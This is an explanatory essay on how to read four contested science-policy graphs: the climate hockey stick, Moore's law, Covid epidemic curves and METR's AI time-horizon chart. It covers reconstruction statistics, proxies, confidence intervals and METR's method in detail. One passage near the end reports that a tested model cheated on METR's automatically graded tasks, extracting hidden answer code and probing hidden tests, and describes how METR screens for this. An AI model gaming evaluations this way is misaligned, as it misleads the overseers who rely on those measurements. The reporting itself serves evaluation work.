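# Contested graphs in science policy: the climate hockey stick, Moore's law, pandemic curves and AI capability charts

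## The four graphs and how to read them

A key figure in a science policy dispute is the one graph that people widely believe a policy argument rests on, whether or not it does. Four well-known examples are the thousand-year temperature curve called the hockey stick, the plots of chip density behind Moore's law, the epidemic curves of the Covid-19 pandemic, and a chart from the nonprofit METR of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Each came out of technical work with its own conventions and soon reached people unfamiliar with them.

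The climate hockey stick comes from Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1999), *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium*, which estimated the hemisphere's average temperature for each year from 1000 to 1980 and plotted thermometer readings up to 1998 beside the estimates. The horizontal axis shows years, and the vertical axis shows how many degrees Celsius each year was above or below the 1902–1980 average. The curve falls by about 0.02 °C a century until industrialisation and then rises steeply, forming the shaft and blade of a hockey stick. The value for 1998 is 0.78 °C, compared with 0.27 °C for 1249, the warmest year on the graph before the twentieth century. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, printed a version in a summary for policymakers. This made the graph part of the dispute over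 the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. In *What is the Hockey Stick Debate About?*, the economist Ross McKitrick complained that a pamphlet promoting the treaty to every household in Canada opened with a claim about the warmest decade of the millennium.

Moore's law began with a 1965 magazine article in which Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip against the year. He saw the number doubling annually and extended the line to 1975. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to about two years. Popular accounts often omit that change. For example, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprinted New York Times report of 2026, states that the yearly doubling held for more than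 50 years. The line entered policy mostly through planning. From the 1990s chipmakers published roadmaps of what their suppliers had to achieve for the doubling to continue, and governments that subsidise chipmaking, or restrict the export of advanced chips, have judged national industries by whether they keep up.

Health agencies and universities published pandemic curves showing daily counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, with the date along the bottom. Modelling groups published similar-looking curves of what an epidemic would do under different policies, often with a horizontal line for the number of intensive-care beds. The most famous set came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. It included an estimate of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus, and the British government ordered a lockdown a week later. The curves became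 part of the dispute over lockdowns in Britain and many other countries.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. Its chart first appeared in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The chart plots AI models by release date against their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model that spring, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Star describes investors, AI enthusiasts and people who fear a catastrophe all reading their own conclusions into the chart. It has been used in arguments for slowing AI development, but its connection to them is looser than the hockey stick's connection to Kyoto. *1,134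 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for means to slow AI if needed. That November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that society could stop the AI laboratories, but he based his argument on a METR report about one company's pace of research, not on the chart.

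### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal additions, but on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 4 minutes to 8. A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same factor in each equal period, therefore appears as a straight line whose slope depends on its doubling time. If a quantity starts at N and doubles every T months, then after t months it reaches N × 2^(t/T). Three doublings multiply it by eight, so with a doubling time of seven months, a time horizon of one hour becomes eight hours after 21 months. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, roughly the increase Moore projected in 1965, from some 60 components on a chip to some 65,000 a decade later.

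Modest differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in growth. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of test tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 on. The first means about 3.6-fold growth a year and the second about 6.9-fold. Over two years, growth would be 13-fold at the first rate and 48-fold at the second, but on the printed chart the two rates differ only in slope.

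A logarithmic axis can also make equal steps look equally hard when they may not be. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for the AI systems, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. The hockey stick avoids this problem because its axis is linear, in degrees. Pandemic curves appeared on both kinds of axis in 2020. The logarithmic version showed early whether growth was slowing, but it made a tenfold rise in deaths look like just one more step up the axis.

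### Proxies

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody measured. There are no thermometer readings from the year 1300, but tree rings can serve as a proxy for temperature because trees near the cold edge of a forest tend to grow wider rings in warm years. Suppose that in the decades with thermometer records, the rings at one site were a tenth of a millimetre wider for every half degree of warmth. A ring from 1300 that is two tenths of a millimetre narrower than the modern average would then suggest a year one degree colder. A reconstruction is an estimate of past temperatures that researchers build from proxies matched to thermometer records.

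Tree rings can stand in for temperature only while warmth controls their growth. Mann and colleagues suspected that some high-altitude trees in the western United States had grown faster because of the extra carbon dioxide in the air, and they adjusted one of their most important series for it. Proxies outside climate science can have the same problem. In the spring of 2020, confirmed cases stood in for infections, but many countries tested few people outside hospitals, so more testing could look like more disease. METR's chart uses the time a skilled person needs as a proxy for a task's difficulty. Moore counted components directly, although many readers have used his count as a proxy for computer speed.

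### Confidence intervals and what they leave out

A confidence interval is a range that expresses statistical uncertainty about an estimate. If its assumptions hold, the procedure used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. If a pollster questions 1,000 people at random and half favour a law, the 95% interval is about 47% to 53%. That range accounts for chance in which people the pollster reached, but not for people who lied or a telephone list that leaves out young people.

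METR's intervals have the same character. Its analysts randomly resample their tasks many times and recompute the result, so the interval shows how much depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. That is often a factor of two in either direction, according to an analysis that METR (2026) published in March. According to the same analysis, the intervals omit noise in the human times, and an estimated 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from November, included this noise and found that the intervals grew by only 14% and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. An error shared by all the timings is the greater danger, because one as large as the usual spread between people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3.

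In the IPCC's version of the hockey stick, the grey band shows the 95% range for single years, but the heavy line inside it is a 50-year average, so the band doesn't show the uncertainty of the line most readers follow. The band also can't account for any change in how trees responded to warmth before there were thermometer records to check them against. Mann and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing of their most influential tree-ring series that relying on that relationship over centuries "demands circumspection".

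### Measurements, scenarios and forecasts

A measurement reports something that has happened, with some error. A scenario is what a model gives if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. A forecast states what someone expects to happen. In household accounts, for example, the bank balance is a measurement. "If we go on spending £200 a week, the account will be empty in five weeks" is a scenario, and "We will run out of money by June" is a forecast. If the family then stops spending, the forecast turns out to be false, but the scenario is still true.

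Graphs often combine estimates, measurements and projections. One figure in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001) covers the years 1000 to 2100. It shows a reconstruction for the Northern Hemisphere up to 1860, thermometer readings for the whole globe from 1860 to 2000, and a projection for each of six scenarios after 2000. All this is plain in the caption, but a reader who follows the line from left to right still moves from estimates for half the planet to measurements for all of it, and then to projections that depend on each scenario's assumptions.

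Extrapolation means extending a fitted curve beyond its data. The result is a scenario if its author attaches a condition, and a forecast if the author vouches for it. Kwa and colleagues gave a scenario in which, if their results carry over to real software work, the trend would bring AI able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) deals with a forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra withdrew the forecast as far too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. Readers who saw only "24 hours" and "12 hours" in a headline might have concluded that AI was falling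 short of the forecast.

The four graphs are different kinds of claim, so each can go wrong in a different way. The hockey stick estimates past temperatures, so later events can't refute it, though better proxies can lead to revisions. Moore's law started as a record of an industry's progress and became the industry's target. Its long survival is weak evidence of a natural regularity, because thousands of engineers were working to keep it true. Pandemic curves mix counts with scenarios. A wrong count is an error, but a scenario may fail to occur only because people acted on it. METR's chart is a statistical estimate in a newly invented unit, the time horizon. Climate scientists could test a tree-ring series against thermometer readings, but there is no independent way to measure time horizons, so it can be unclear what the unit means even where the arithmetic is sound.

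### An order of work

Anyone who has to make, judge or defend a graph like these does well to ask first which data and choices produced the curve, and then what the vertical axis measures. The answers help determine how far the line can be extended beyond its data, whether its audience is helping to make it come true, and whether it is a forecast at all. After that, it is worth tracing how people came to use the graph in a policy argument, and asking whether a law or agreement could limit the quantity it shows.

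Criticism comes after that, because how much it matters depends on what the policy argument relies on. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons, some by as much as a fifth. The correction matters to someone who needs to know whether one model can do a twelve-hour task, but it matters little to someone whose case rests on steady doubling over six years. Correcting errors and choosing reviewers come next, since a reviewer needs a defined question. In 2005 and 2006, at the request of the chairman of the House science committee, the US National Research Council examined how temperature had varied over 2,000 years, based on proxy records, and how certain the answer was. The effect of a dispute on the reputation of the graph's makers can only be judged last, once it is clear which charges were sound.

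### Limits of the comparison

The four graphs differ in age. Moore's line is more than sixty years old and the hockey stick more than twenty-five. Since the hockey stick appeared, other teams have published over two dozen large-scale temperature reconstructions using various methods and proxies, and these broadly agree that recent warmth is unusual. METR's chart is less than two years old. The outside reanalyses by Nguyen and Fithian and by ErnestScribbler use METR's own measurements, so they can find faults in the statistics but cannot show whether a different set of tasks would give the same trend.

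The sciences behind the graphs also differ in maturity. In 2020, epidemiologists had decades of theory but were applying it to a virus a few months old. METR's researchers are still developing their measure of AI capability while the models outgrow it. In May 2026 they added a warning to the chart's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks they had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

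The four graphs also differ in who gains from them. Oil and coal companies stood to lose from the hockey stick, and lobbyists they funded attacked it. Chipmakers profited as long as customers believed in Moore's law. Governments used pandemic curves to justify their orders. A steep line on METR's chart helps a company that wants investors, but it also helps a campaigner who wants that company to slow down. METR gets most of its money from philanthropy, but it accepts free computing credits from the AI companies whose models it tests and depends on them for access. Mann and colleagues posted their data online for anyone to download, while METR keeps most of its tasks private, partly so that companies cannot train models on them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had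 found most informative.

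## Checking how a curve was made: the thousand-year temperature graph

The hockey stick comes from two papers by Mann, Bradley and Hughes. *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries* (1998) reconstructed yearly temperatures back to 1400, and their 1999 paper extended the same method back to 1000 with far fewer records. Critics focused most of their technical work on the 1998 paper, especially its earliest half-century, 1400 to 1449. But the claim people remember, that the 1990s were the warmest decade in a thousand years, also depends on the 1999 paper's reconstruction of the four centuries before 1400.

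### From tree rings to degrees

Mann and colleagues started from 415 records. About nine in ten were tree-ring series, and the rest were ice cores, corals and a few very long thermometer and rainfall records. The tree-ring sites were concentrated in a few regions, chiefly North America, so a plain average would have been mostly a record of the American West. To avoid that, they used principal component analysis to reduce each dense network of sites to a few summary series. The technique combines many series into one weighted sum, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible. That sum is the first principal component, or PC1. Repeating the procedure on the remaining variation gives PC2, and so on. If most of 70 sites have wide and narrow rings in the same years, PC1 will follow that shared pattern, and a pattern confined to 15 sites will normally appear in a later component.

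The number of series falls quickly further back in time. After the summarising, there were 112 for 1820, 57 for 1600, 22 for 1400 and 12 for the year 1000. The 12 were three components summarising 28 North American tree-ring sites, six tree-ring records from northern Scandinavia, the Polar Urals, Tasmania, Patagonia, Morocco and France, and three measurements of ice from Greenland and Peru. Mann and colleagues repeated the calibration for each period with the series that reached back that far.

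To convert tree rings into temperatures, they first applied principal component analysis to thermometer readings from 1,082 points around the globe. This gave them a small set of typical temperature maps. The leading map essentially shows the twentieth-century warming, and it accounts for 73% of the variation in the hemisphere's average. They then measured how strongly each proxy had followed each map from 1902 to 1980. They stopped at 1980 because many proxy series end around then. Finally, for each earlier year, they found the strengths of the maps that best fitted that year's proxies. Before 1450, the proxies were only good enough to estimate the strength of the leading map.

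To see how the backward step weights different proxies, suppose proxy A moved 2 units per degree between 1902 and 1980, and proxy B moved half a unit. In 1430, A is 1 unit below its average and B is exactly average. A alone implies that 1430 was 0.5 °C colder than average, and B alone implies no difference. The least-squares estimate from both is 0.47 °C colder, very close to A's. A series that rose steeply with measured temperatures in the twentieth century therefore gets a lot of weight in every earlier century, whatever made it rise.

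Mann and colleagues held back thermometer readings from 1854 to 1901, which existed for 219 of the points, and checked the reconstruction against them. Their main score, now usually called the reduction of error (RE), divides the reconstruction's squared errors by those from guessing the 1902–1980 average every year, then subtracts the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the guess scores 0. The network reaching back to 1400 scored 0.51, and the sparser one reaching back to 1000 scored 0.34.

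The error band came from the gaps between reconstructed and measured temperatures in the calibration years, doubled to give two standard errors on either side. In 1998 those gaps looked like random noise. In their 1999 paper, Mann and colleagues found that the twelve-series network left about five times as much slow, century-scale drift unexplained as random noise would, so they widened the band for the years before 1600. Even the wider band depends on the list of proxies and the way of summarising them being right, and critics later attacked both choices.

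The text of the 1999 paper was more cautious than its graph. The eleventh and twelfth centuries averaged 0.04 °C below the 1902–1980 mean and the twentieth century 0.07 °C above it, a gap within one standard error. The last decade of the record stood out at 0.45 °C above the mean, compared with 0.11 °C for 1166–1175, the warmest decade before the twentieth century. The 0.45 °C figure comes from thermometers and the 0.11 °C figure from proxies.

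### The centring error

Principal component analysis measures variation around a central value, so the analyst first subtracts an average from each series. This is usually the average over the whole series, here 1400 to 1980. Mann and colleagues' computer code instead subtracted the average for 1902–1980, which their 1998 paper did not mention. Huybers, an oceanographer who replied to the critics, guessed that they chose this period because the records had different lengths and almost all of them covered those years.

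The effect follows from a line of algebra. For n values with mean m, the sum of squared distances from some other point c equals the sum of squared distances from m, plus n(m − c)². A series of 581 yearly values with a standard deviation of 1 has a sum of squares of 581 about its own mean. If its 1902–1980 average lies 1 unit away from its long-term mean, measuring from that average adds another 581, which doubles the total to 1,162. Principal component analysis gives more weight to series with larger sums of squares, so this series now counts for twice as much, even though the tree-ring data are the same.

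The slip also makes unrelated series look related. Suppose two uncorrelated series each have a recent average 1 unit above their long-term mean. When their yearly values are measured from the recent averages, the products add up to 581 instead of roughly zero. Each series has a sum of squares of 1,162, so the two appear to have a correlation of 0.5. The analysis then combines them, and their shared feature is a bend at 1902. If one of them bends down, the analysis flips its sign and still combines it with the other.

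Stephen McIntyre, who worked in mineral exploration in Toronto, and McKitrick found the step in code on Mann's file server. *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2005) defined a "hockey stick index" as the gap between a series' 1902–1980 mean and its 1400–1980 mean, in standard deviations. By the algebra above, off-centring multiplies a series' sum of squares by 1 plus the square of this index. It multiplies the sum for Sheep Mountain, a California site with an index of 1.6, by about 3.6, and leaves the sum for a site with an index near zero almost unchanged.

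They then ran the method on noise. Each of 10,000 artificial networks had 70 series of 581 years, with the persistence of real tree rings (a wide ring tends to follow a wide ring) but no trend. With the off-centre method, PC1 had an index of at least 1 in more than 99% of the networks, compared with 15.3% under ordinary centring. At a stricter cut-off of 1.5, the shares were 73% and 0.1%.

This result concerns the summary of one regional network, not a finished temperature curve. The off-centre PC1 of a noise network typically accounted for 13% of the network's variance, and for 23% at the 99th percentile, while the real North American PC1 accounted for 38%. So the real trees do contain a hockey-stick pattern, which the error enlarged and made the leading component. These percentages do not show whether the pattern records temperature.

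The specialists who checked the arithmetic agreed about the bias. Huybers (2005) and von Storch and Zorita (2005) published separate papers titled *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*. Huybers reproduced the bias in his own simulations, and von Storch and Zorita advised against such centring in future. Mann and colleagues had acknowledged the step in a 2004 correction but maintained that it did not affect the results. Mann, posting as mike (2005) on the blog RealClimate, also rejected the charge in *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick*.

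### How much the correction changes

When McIntyre and McKitrick centred the 70 North American series over their full length, PC1 lost its hockey-stick shape and its share of the variance fell from 38% to 18%. The hockey-stick shape appeared instead in PC4, which accounted for less than 8% of the variance. They concluded that it was not the dominant pattern in North American tree rings.

Huybers thought this overstated the bias, because McIntyre and McKitrick had centred the series without scaling them to equal variance. Some trees respond more strongly than others to the same weather, so the series with the biggest swings dominated PC1. When he did both, PC1 had an index of 0.8, between Mann's 1.6 and McIntyre and McKitrick's 0.3. In *Reply to comment by Huybers*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) answered that tree-ring series already come in common units, and that only 2 of the 70 had the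 very small variances he was concerned about. They added that a valid reconstruction should not depend on such a choice. Anyone checking a curve therefore needs to see both results when two defensible ways of processing the data give different shapes.

The number of components the analyst keeps matters most for the final graph. The calibration step rescales every series to equal variance, so PC4 is treated the same as PC1 and weighted by how well it matches the warming. The bent pattern is in PC4, so it is included if the analyst keeps four components but not if they keep two.

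Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, two American climate researchers, tested this by rebuilding the whole procedure. Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, reproduced the 1998 curve closely and then changed the disputed choices one at a time. Besides the centring, they looked at the Gaspé series, a tree-ring record from eastern Canada with very few trees in its early years, and at the bristlecone pines discussed below. They also tested a version that McIntyre and McKitrick had published in 2003, which left out many of the proxies and made the fifteenth century warmer than the twentieth. These are their results for the network covering 1400–1449:

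| Version | RE for 1854–1901 | Excess warmth of its 1854–1901 average (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 method, rebuilt | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Without Gaspé, original centring | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Without Gaspé, full-length centring | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| No principal components, all series used singly | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| No principal components, no bristlecones | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Full-length centring, without Gaspé or bristlecones | −0.20 | 0.19 |
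| McIntyre and McKitrick's 2003 version | −0.57 | 0.19 |

The average measured temperature for 1854–1901 was 0.19 °C below the 1902–1980 mean, and the last two versions reproduced none of this difference. The 2003 reconstruction, which showed a warm fifteenth century, was therefore not a credible replacement for the hockey stick. In 2005, McIntyre and McKitrick took no position on which way of summarising tree rings was best.

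With enough principal components kept, centring the data over their full length raised the reconstructed temperatures for the early fifteenth century by about 0.05 °C. Dropping the Gaspé record raised them by about another 0.05 °C. With both changes, the graph kept its hockey-stick shape. The warmest year was 1402, at 0.26 °C, about 0.6 °C below the late twentieth century.

Wahl and Ammann also suggested that the original centring might be preferable because it scored better. This is harder to accept, because the faulty centring gives more weight to series whose twentieth-century average differs from their long-term average, and RE is higher when a reconstruction gets the difference between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries right. One would therefore expect the bias itself to produce a better score.

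Von Storch and Zorita tested the procedure on a climate model's simulated temperatures for the past thousand years. They added noise to make artificial proxies, then ran the procedure with each kind of centring. The results differed by 0.006 to 0.03 °C, depending on the noise. McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Reply to comment by von Storch and Zorita*, objected that the artificial proxies had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with local temperature, whereas the correlations for the North American tree rings behind the fifteenth-century curve averaged close to zero. They also suspected that the test had not reproduced the faulty step. In *More on von Storch* (2005), on his blog Climate Audit, McIntyre pointed out that centring does not change a correlation matrix, so an analysis that starts from one cannot show the fault.

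The model test still indicates that the centring does little harm when the proxies track temperature reasonably well, but it leaves open whether the tree rings did.

### The bristlecone pines

Bristlecone pines and the closely related foxtail pines grow slowly at high altitude in the western United States and can live for thousands of years. Fifteen sites of these trees accounted for 93% of the variance of the off-centre PC1. When McIntyre and McKitrick later removed the sites one by one, PC1 kept a strong bend until only three were left. The trees' rings had an average correlation of 0.01 with local temperature, but many tracked the rise of carbon dioxide, which may itself have made the trees grow faster.

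In the 1999 paper, Mann and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing PC1 with a tree-ring series from the northern edge of the Canadian and Alaskan forest, where they saw no reason to expect the same effect. The two series agreed closely from 1400 to 1800, then diverged. The gap between them grew alongside carbon dioxide until the twentieth century, when the gap levelled off, and they subtracted it from PC1. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on the northern series being right, and their explanation for the levelling-off, that the extra growth had reached a limit, was a guess.

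Wahl and Ammann defended the trees on different grounds. The method does not require a proxy to follow local temperature, only some large-scale pattern linked to temperature. Rainfall in the American West depends on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, which also affects global temperature. They argued that the bristlecones must carry such information, since the reconstruction scored much worse for 1400–1449 without them. McIntyre and McKitrick thought the burden of proof lay with whoever uses a proxy, and that it had not been met for trees with no correlation to local temperature. They also pointed out that a PC1 in a folder on Mann's server, calculated without 20 bristlecone sites, had no hockey-stick shape.

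Wahl and Ammann's evidence for using the bristlecones is thin because it rests on one test against 48 years of thermometer readings. The bristlecones make little difference after 1450, when the reconstruction passes with or without them: RE was 0.42 or 0.43 without them, against 0.44 for the rebuilt original. They matter much more before 1450. Wahl and Ammann did not test the years before 1400, and Mann and colleagues reported that the network reaching back to 1000 could not pass validation without its North American PC1. The first four centuries of the graph therefore had the weakest support.

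### What the validation score can show

McIntyre and McKitrick also disputed the validation. Mann and colleagues had estimated that noise would score above an RE of 0.0 only one time in a hundred, which made their score of 0.51 highly significant. McIntyre and McKitrick ran the same test on their artificial PC1s and found that noise reached 0.59 one time in a hundred. They also calculated r², the squared correlation, which measures whether a reconstruction gets the warm and cold years in the right order. For the 1400 network it was close to zero, at 0.02.

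Huybers found that McIntyre and McKitrick's simulation did not rescale the artificial series to match the variance of the thermometer record. With that step added, the threshold fell back to 0.0. McIntyre and McKitrick added the rescaling, surrounded each artificial PC1 with 21 series of pure noise to imitate the real network of 22, and got a threshold of 0.54. When Ammann and Wahl made similar objections, McIntyre and McKitrick complained in *Reply to Ammann and Wahl* (2005) that the two were repeating Huybers. Wahl and Ammann kept the threshold at zero in 2007 and referred readers to a companion paper, *The importance of the geophysical context in statistical evaluations* (Ammann and Wahl, 2007), for the simulations.

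So the same 0.51 passes comfortably or fails narrowly, depending on how one builds the noise. The combination of a good RE and an r² of almost zero is easier to explain. RE depends partly on getting the average of the test period right, while r² doesn't depend on the average at all. Wahl and Ammann's figures imply that a flat line at the correct average for 1854–1901 would score an RE of about 0.57, more than the 0.48 of their rebuilt curve. They argued that RE was the fairer measure because the dispute was about half-centuries, not single years. That is reasonable, but it reduces the test to one comparison between two periods, and any series that rose in the twentieth century has a good chance of passing.

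Wahl and Ammann also published the r² values, which are below 0.02 for every network before 1750. They had doubts about the sparse early thermometer data, and noted that other checks suggested better year-to-year performance. Still, the low values weaken any claim about a single year, so "the 1990s were probably the warmest decade" is better supported than "1998 was probably the warmest year".

### The flat early centuries

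The shaft of the hockey stick may also be too straight. Least-squares fits to noisy data tend to pull estimates towards the average of the calibration years. Those years, 1902–1980, were warmer than most of the earlier centuries, so cold periods tend to look milder than they were. Wahl and Ammann found a small underestimate of the cooling, up to about 0.04 °C, but said the true figure might be larger. Von Storch's group had reported a much larger underestimate in 2004 using a climate model, but had removed the warming trend from its data before calibrating, which Mann and colleagues had not done. With the trend left in, the model gave an underestimate of at most about 0.2 °C, out of a total temperature range of 1.3 °C.

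This fault means the graph probably understates how much the climate varied before industrialization, and anyone using the graph to judge how much temperatures can change naturally should allow for that. The fault is not evidence that the Middle Ages were warmer than the 1990s.

### Trees that stop tracking temperature

A different problem, known as divergence, affects some trees in the far north. In 1998 Keith Briffa, a tree-ring specialist at the University of East Anglia, and his colleagues reported that wood density in many northern forests had followed summer temperatures well until about 1960. After that, measured temperatures rose more than the wood density indicated.

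Several explanations are plausible. Warmer summers dry out the soil, so water begins to limit growth where cold used to. Trees may also stop growing faster above a certain temperature. Air pollution dimmed the sunlight over much of the hemisphere in those decades, and ozone can damage needles. Part of the effect may be statistical, because researchers correct for the natural slowing of growth as a tree ages, and this correction is least reliable at the ends of a series. The causes probably differ by place, since some sites diverge while others nearby do not.

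If tree rings do not reflect warmth now, they may not have reflected it in the eleventh century either, in which case a reconstruction based on them would make medieval times look too cool. The best evidence against this comes from Edward Cook and colleagues, who in 2004 compared northern tree-ring records with records from further south. The two groups diverged in recent decades but agreed in earlier centuries, including medieval ones. This makes a modern cause more likely, but does not rule out that tree rings also understate medieval warmth.

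The hockey stick is less affected by divergence than other graphs of its time, because its most influential trees had the opposite fault and grew faster than warming could explain. The divergence showed most clearly in Briffa's own reconstruction, which the IPCC plotted only as far as 1960, and it was the "decline" in the best known of the emails that hackers released in 2009. Leaving out the years after 1960 keeps a misleading line off the chart, but it also removes the evidence readers need to decide how far to trust the same trees as a record of temperatures in 1100.

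### Later reconstructions

Later teams had more records and often used simpler methods. Many just averaged the proxies and scaled the result to thermometer readings, so the centring error could not arise. In 2019 the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international network of researchers who study past climates, reconstructed global temperature for the past 2,000 years using seven statistical methods and a worldwide collection of proxies. With all seven, the fastest warming over periods of 20 years or more came in the second half of the twentieth century. A companion study found that the warmest period of the two millennia fell in the twentieth century for more than 98% of the globe, while earlier warm and cold spells came at different times in different regions.

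The IPCC used the consortium's curve in the opening figure of its 2021 summary for policymakers, joined to thermometer readings from 1850 to 2020. Both lines show ten-year averages, so readers can't pick out single years as they could in the 1999 graph. The IPCC says there that the world has warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period over at least the last 2,000 years.

These results match the 1999 graph on the blade and the long cooling before it, but differ on how much temperatures varied along the shaft. In 2005, Anders Moberg and colleagues combined tree rings with slower-changing records such as lake sediments. They found that the years around 1000 to 1100 were about as warm as the twentieth century before 1990, and that temperatures around 1600 were about 0.7 °C below the 1961–1990 average. No century average in the 1999 curve is nearly that cold. Temperatures measured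 down boreholes, which preserve a blurred record of past surface temperatures, also suggest that the early centuries were colder than Mann's graph shows. Wahl and Ammann thought some of these studies exaggerated the swings, and the size of the pre-industrial variations is still less certain than the recent warming.

The later curves are not fully independent of the first because they share some of the same tree-ring and ice-core records. The main criticism in 2005 was that the result depended on the statistics. Agreement between seven statistical methods shows that it does not, but this agreement cannot correct a fault in a tree-ring record that all seven use. Reconstructions from boreholes and glacier lengths help with this problem because they don't use tree rings.

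Jan Esper and colleagues reported in 2024 that the summer of 2023 was the warmest in 2,000 years over land outside the tropics in the Northern Hemisphere, exceeding the range of natural variation by more than half a degree. It was 3.93 °C warmer than the coldest summer in their record, in 536, which followed a large volcanic eruption. Temperatures in single summers over land vary much more than yearly averages for a whole hemisphere, so that range can't be compared directly with the 1999 graph, but it gives some idea of how much variation the graph's smooth line leaves out.

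## Checking what the vertical axis measures: METR's time horizon

The hockey stick dispute was about whether tree rings could stand in for temperature, and everyone agreed on what a degree Celsius was. METR's chart is open to a more basic doubt, about the unit itself. "Time horizon" refers to how long the tasks take people, though it sounds like the length of time an AI can keep working, and the tasks come from a fairly narrow range of work.

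### From a task to a point on the chart

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark. The first collection had 170. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Finding and fixing an error in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours. Some tasks produce a score on a sliding scale, which Kwa and colleagues converted to pass or fail by setting the pass mark at a level that people had reached.

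METR then pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and cybersecurity specialists to do the same tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools, and times them. These timings are the human baselines. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which for two people is the square root of the product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR leaves out failed attempts. On the longer tasks in the first collection, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For tasks without usable timings, METR relies on someone's estimate.

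METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read files and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task. METR now does six runs per task, or roughly 1,000 per model across the whole collection. Many tasks come in families of close relatives, so a model that is good at one family could gain too much from it. To limit this, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

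Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Written in terms of doublings, it is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the model's chance of passing, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The fit gives s and h. If t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. That makes h the 50% time horizon, which METR plots against the date the developer announced the model. The number s sets how quickly the odds worsen as tasks get longer.

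One weakness of this method is that a program that marks work automatically can be fooled. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold (METR 2026). In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. METR normally searches for them with keyword filters and other AI models, then has several people check the suspicious ones.

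The method also needs tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly everything, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the data, and the 50% point has to be extrapolated. METR noted in January 2026 that even its enlarged collection had few tasks that the latest models could not do, so its later warning about readings above 16 hours should be taken literally.

### What two published numbers imply

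For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, also reports METR's 80% figure of 25 minutes, and these two numbers determine the whole curve.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 137 minutes down to 25 is 2.45 halvings, so s ≈ 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565. Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. An eight-hour (480-minute) task is 1.81 doublings above 137 minutes, which gives log-odds of −1.02, odds of about 0.36 to 1, and a chance of success of about 26%. For a 40-hour task, the chance would be about 9%.

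A "two-hour" model therefore has some chance of finishing a day's work and a real chance of failing at half an hour's. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, which is why 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and why a headline number can be a poor guide to what a model does reliably.

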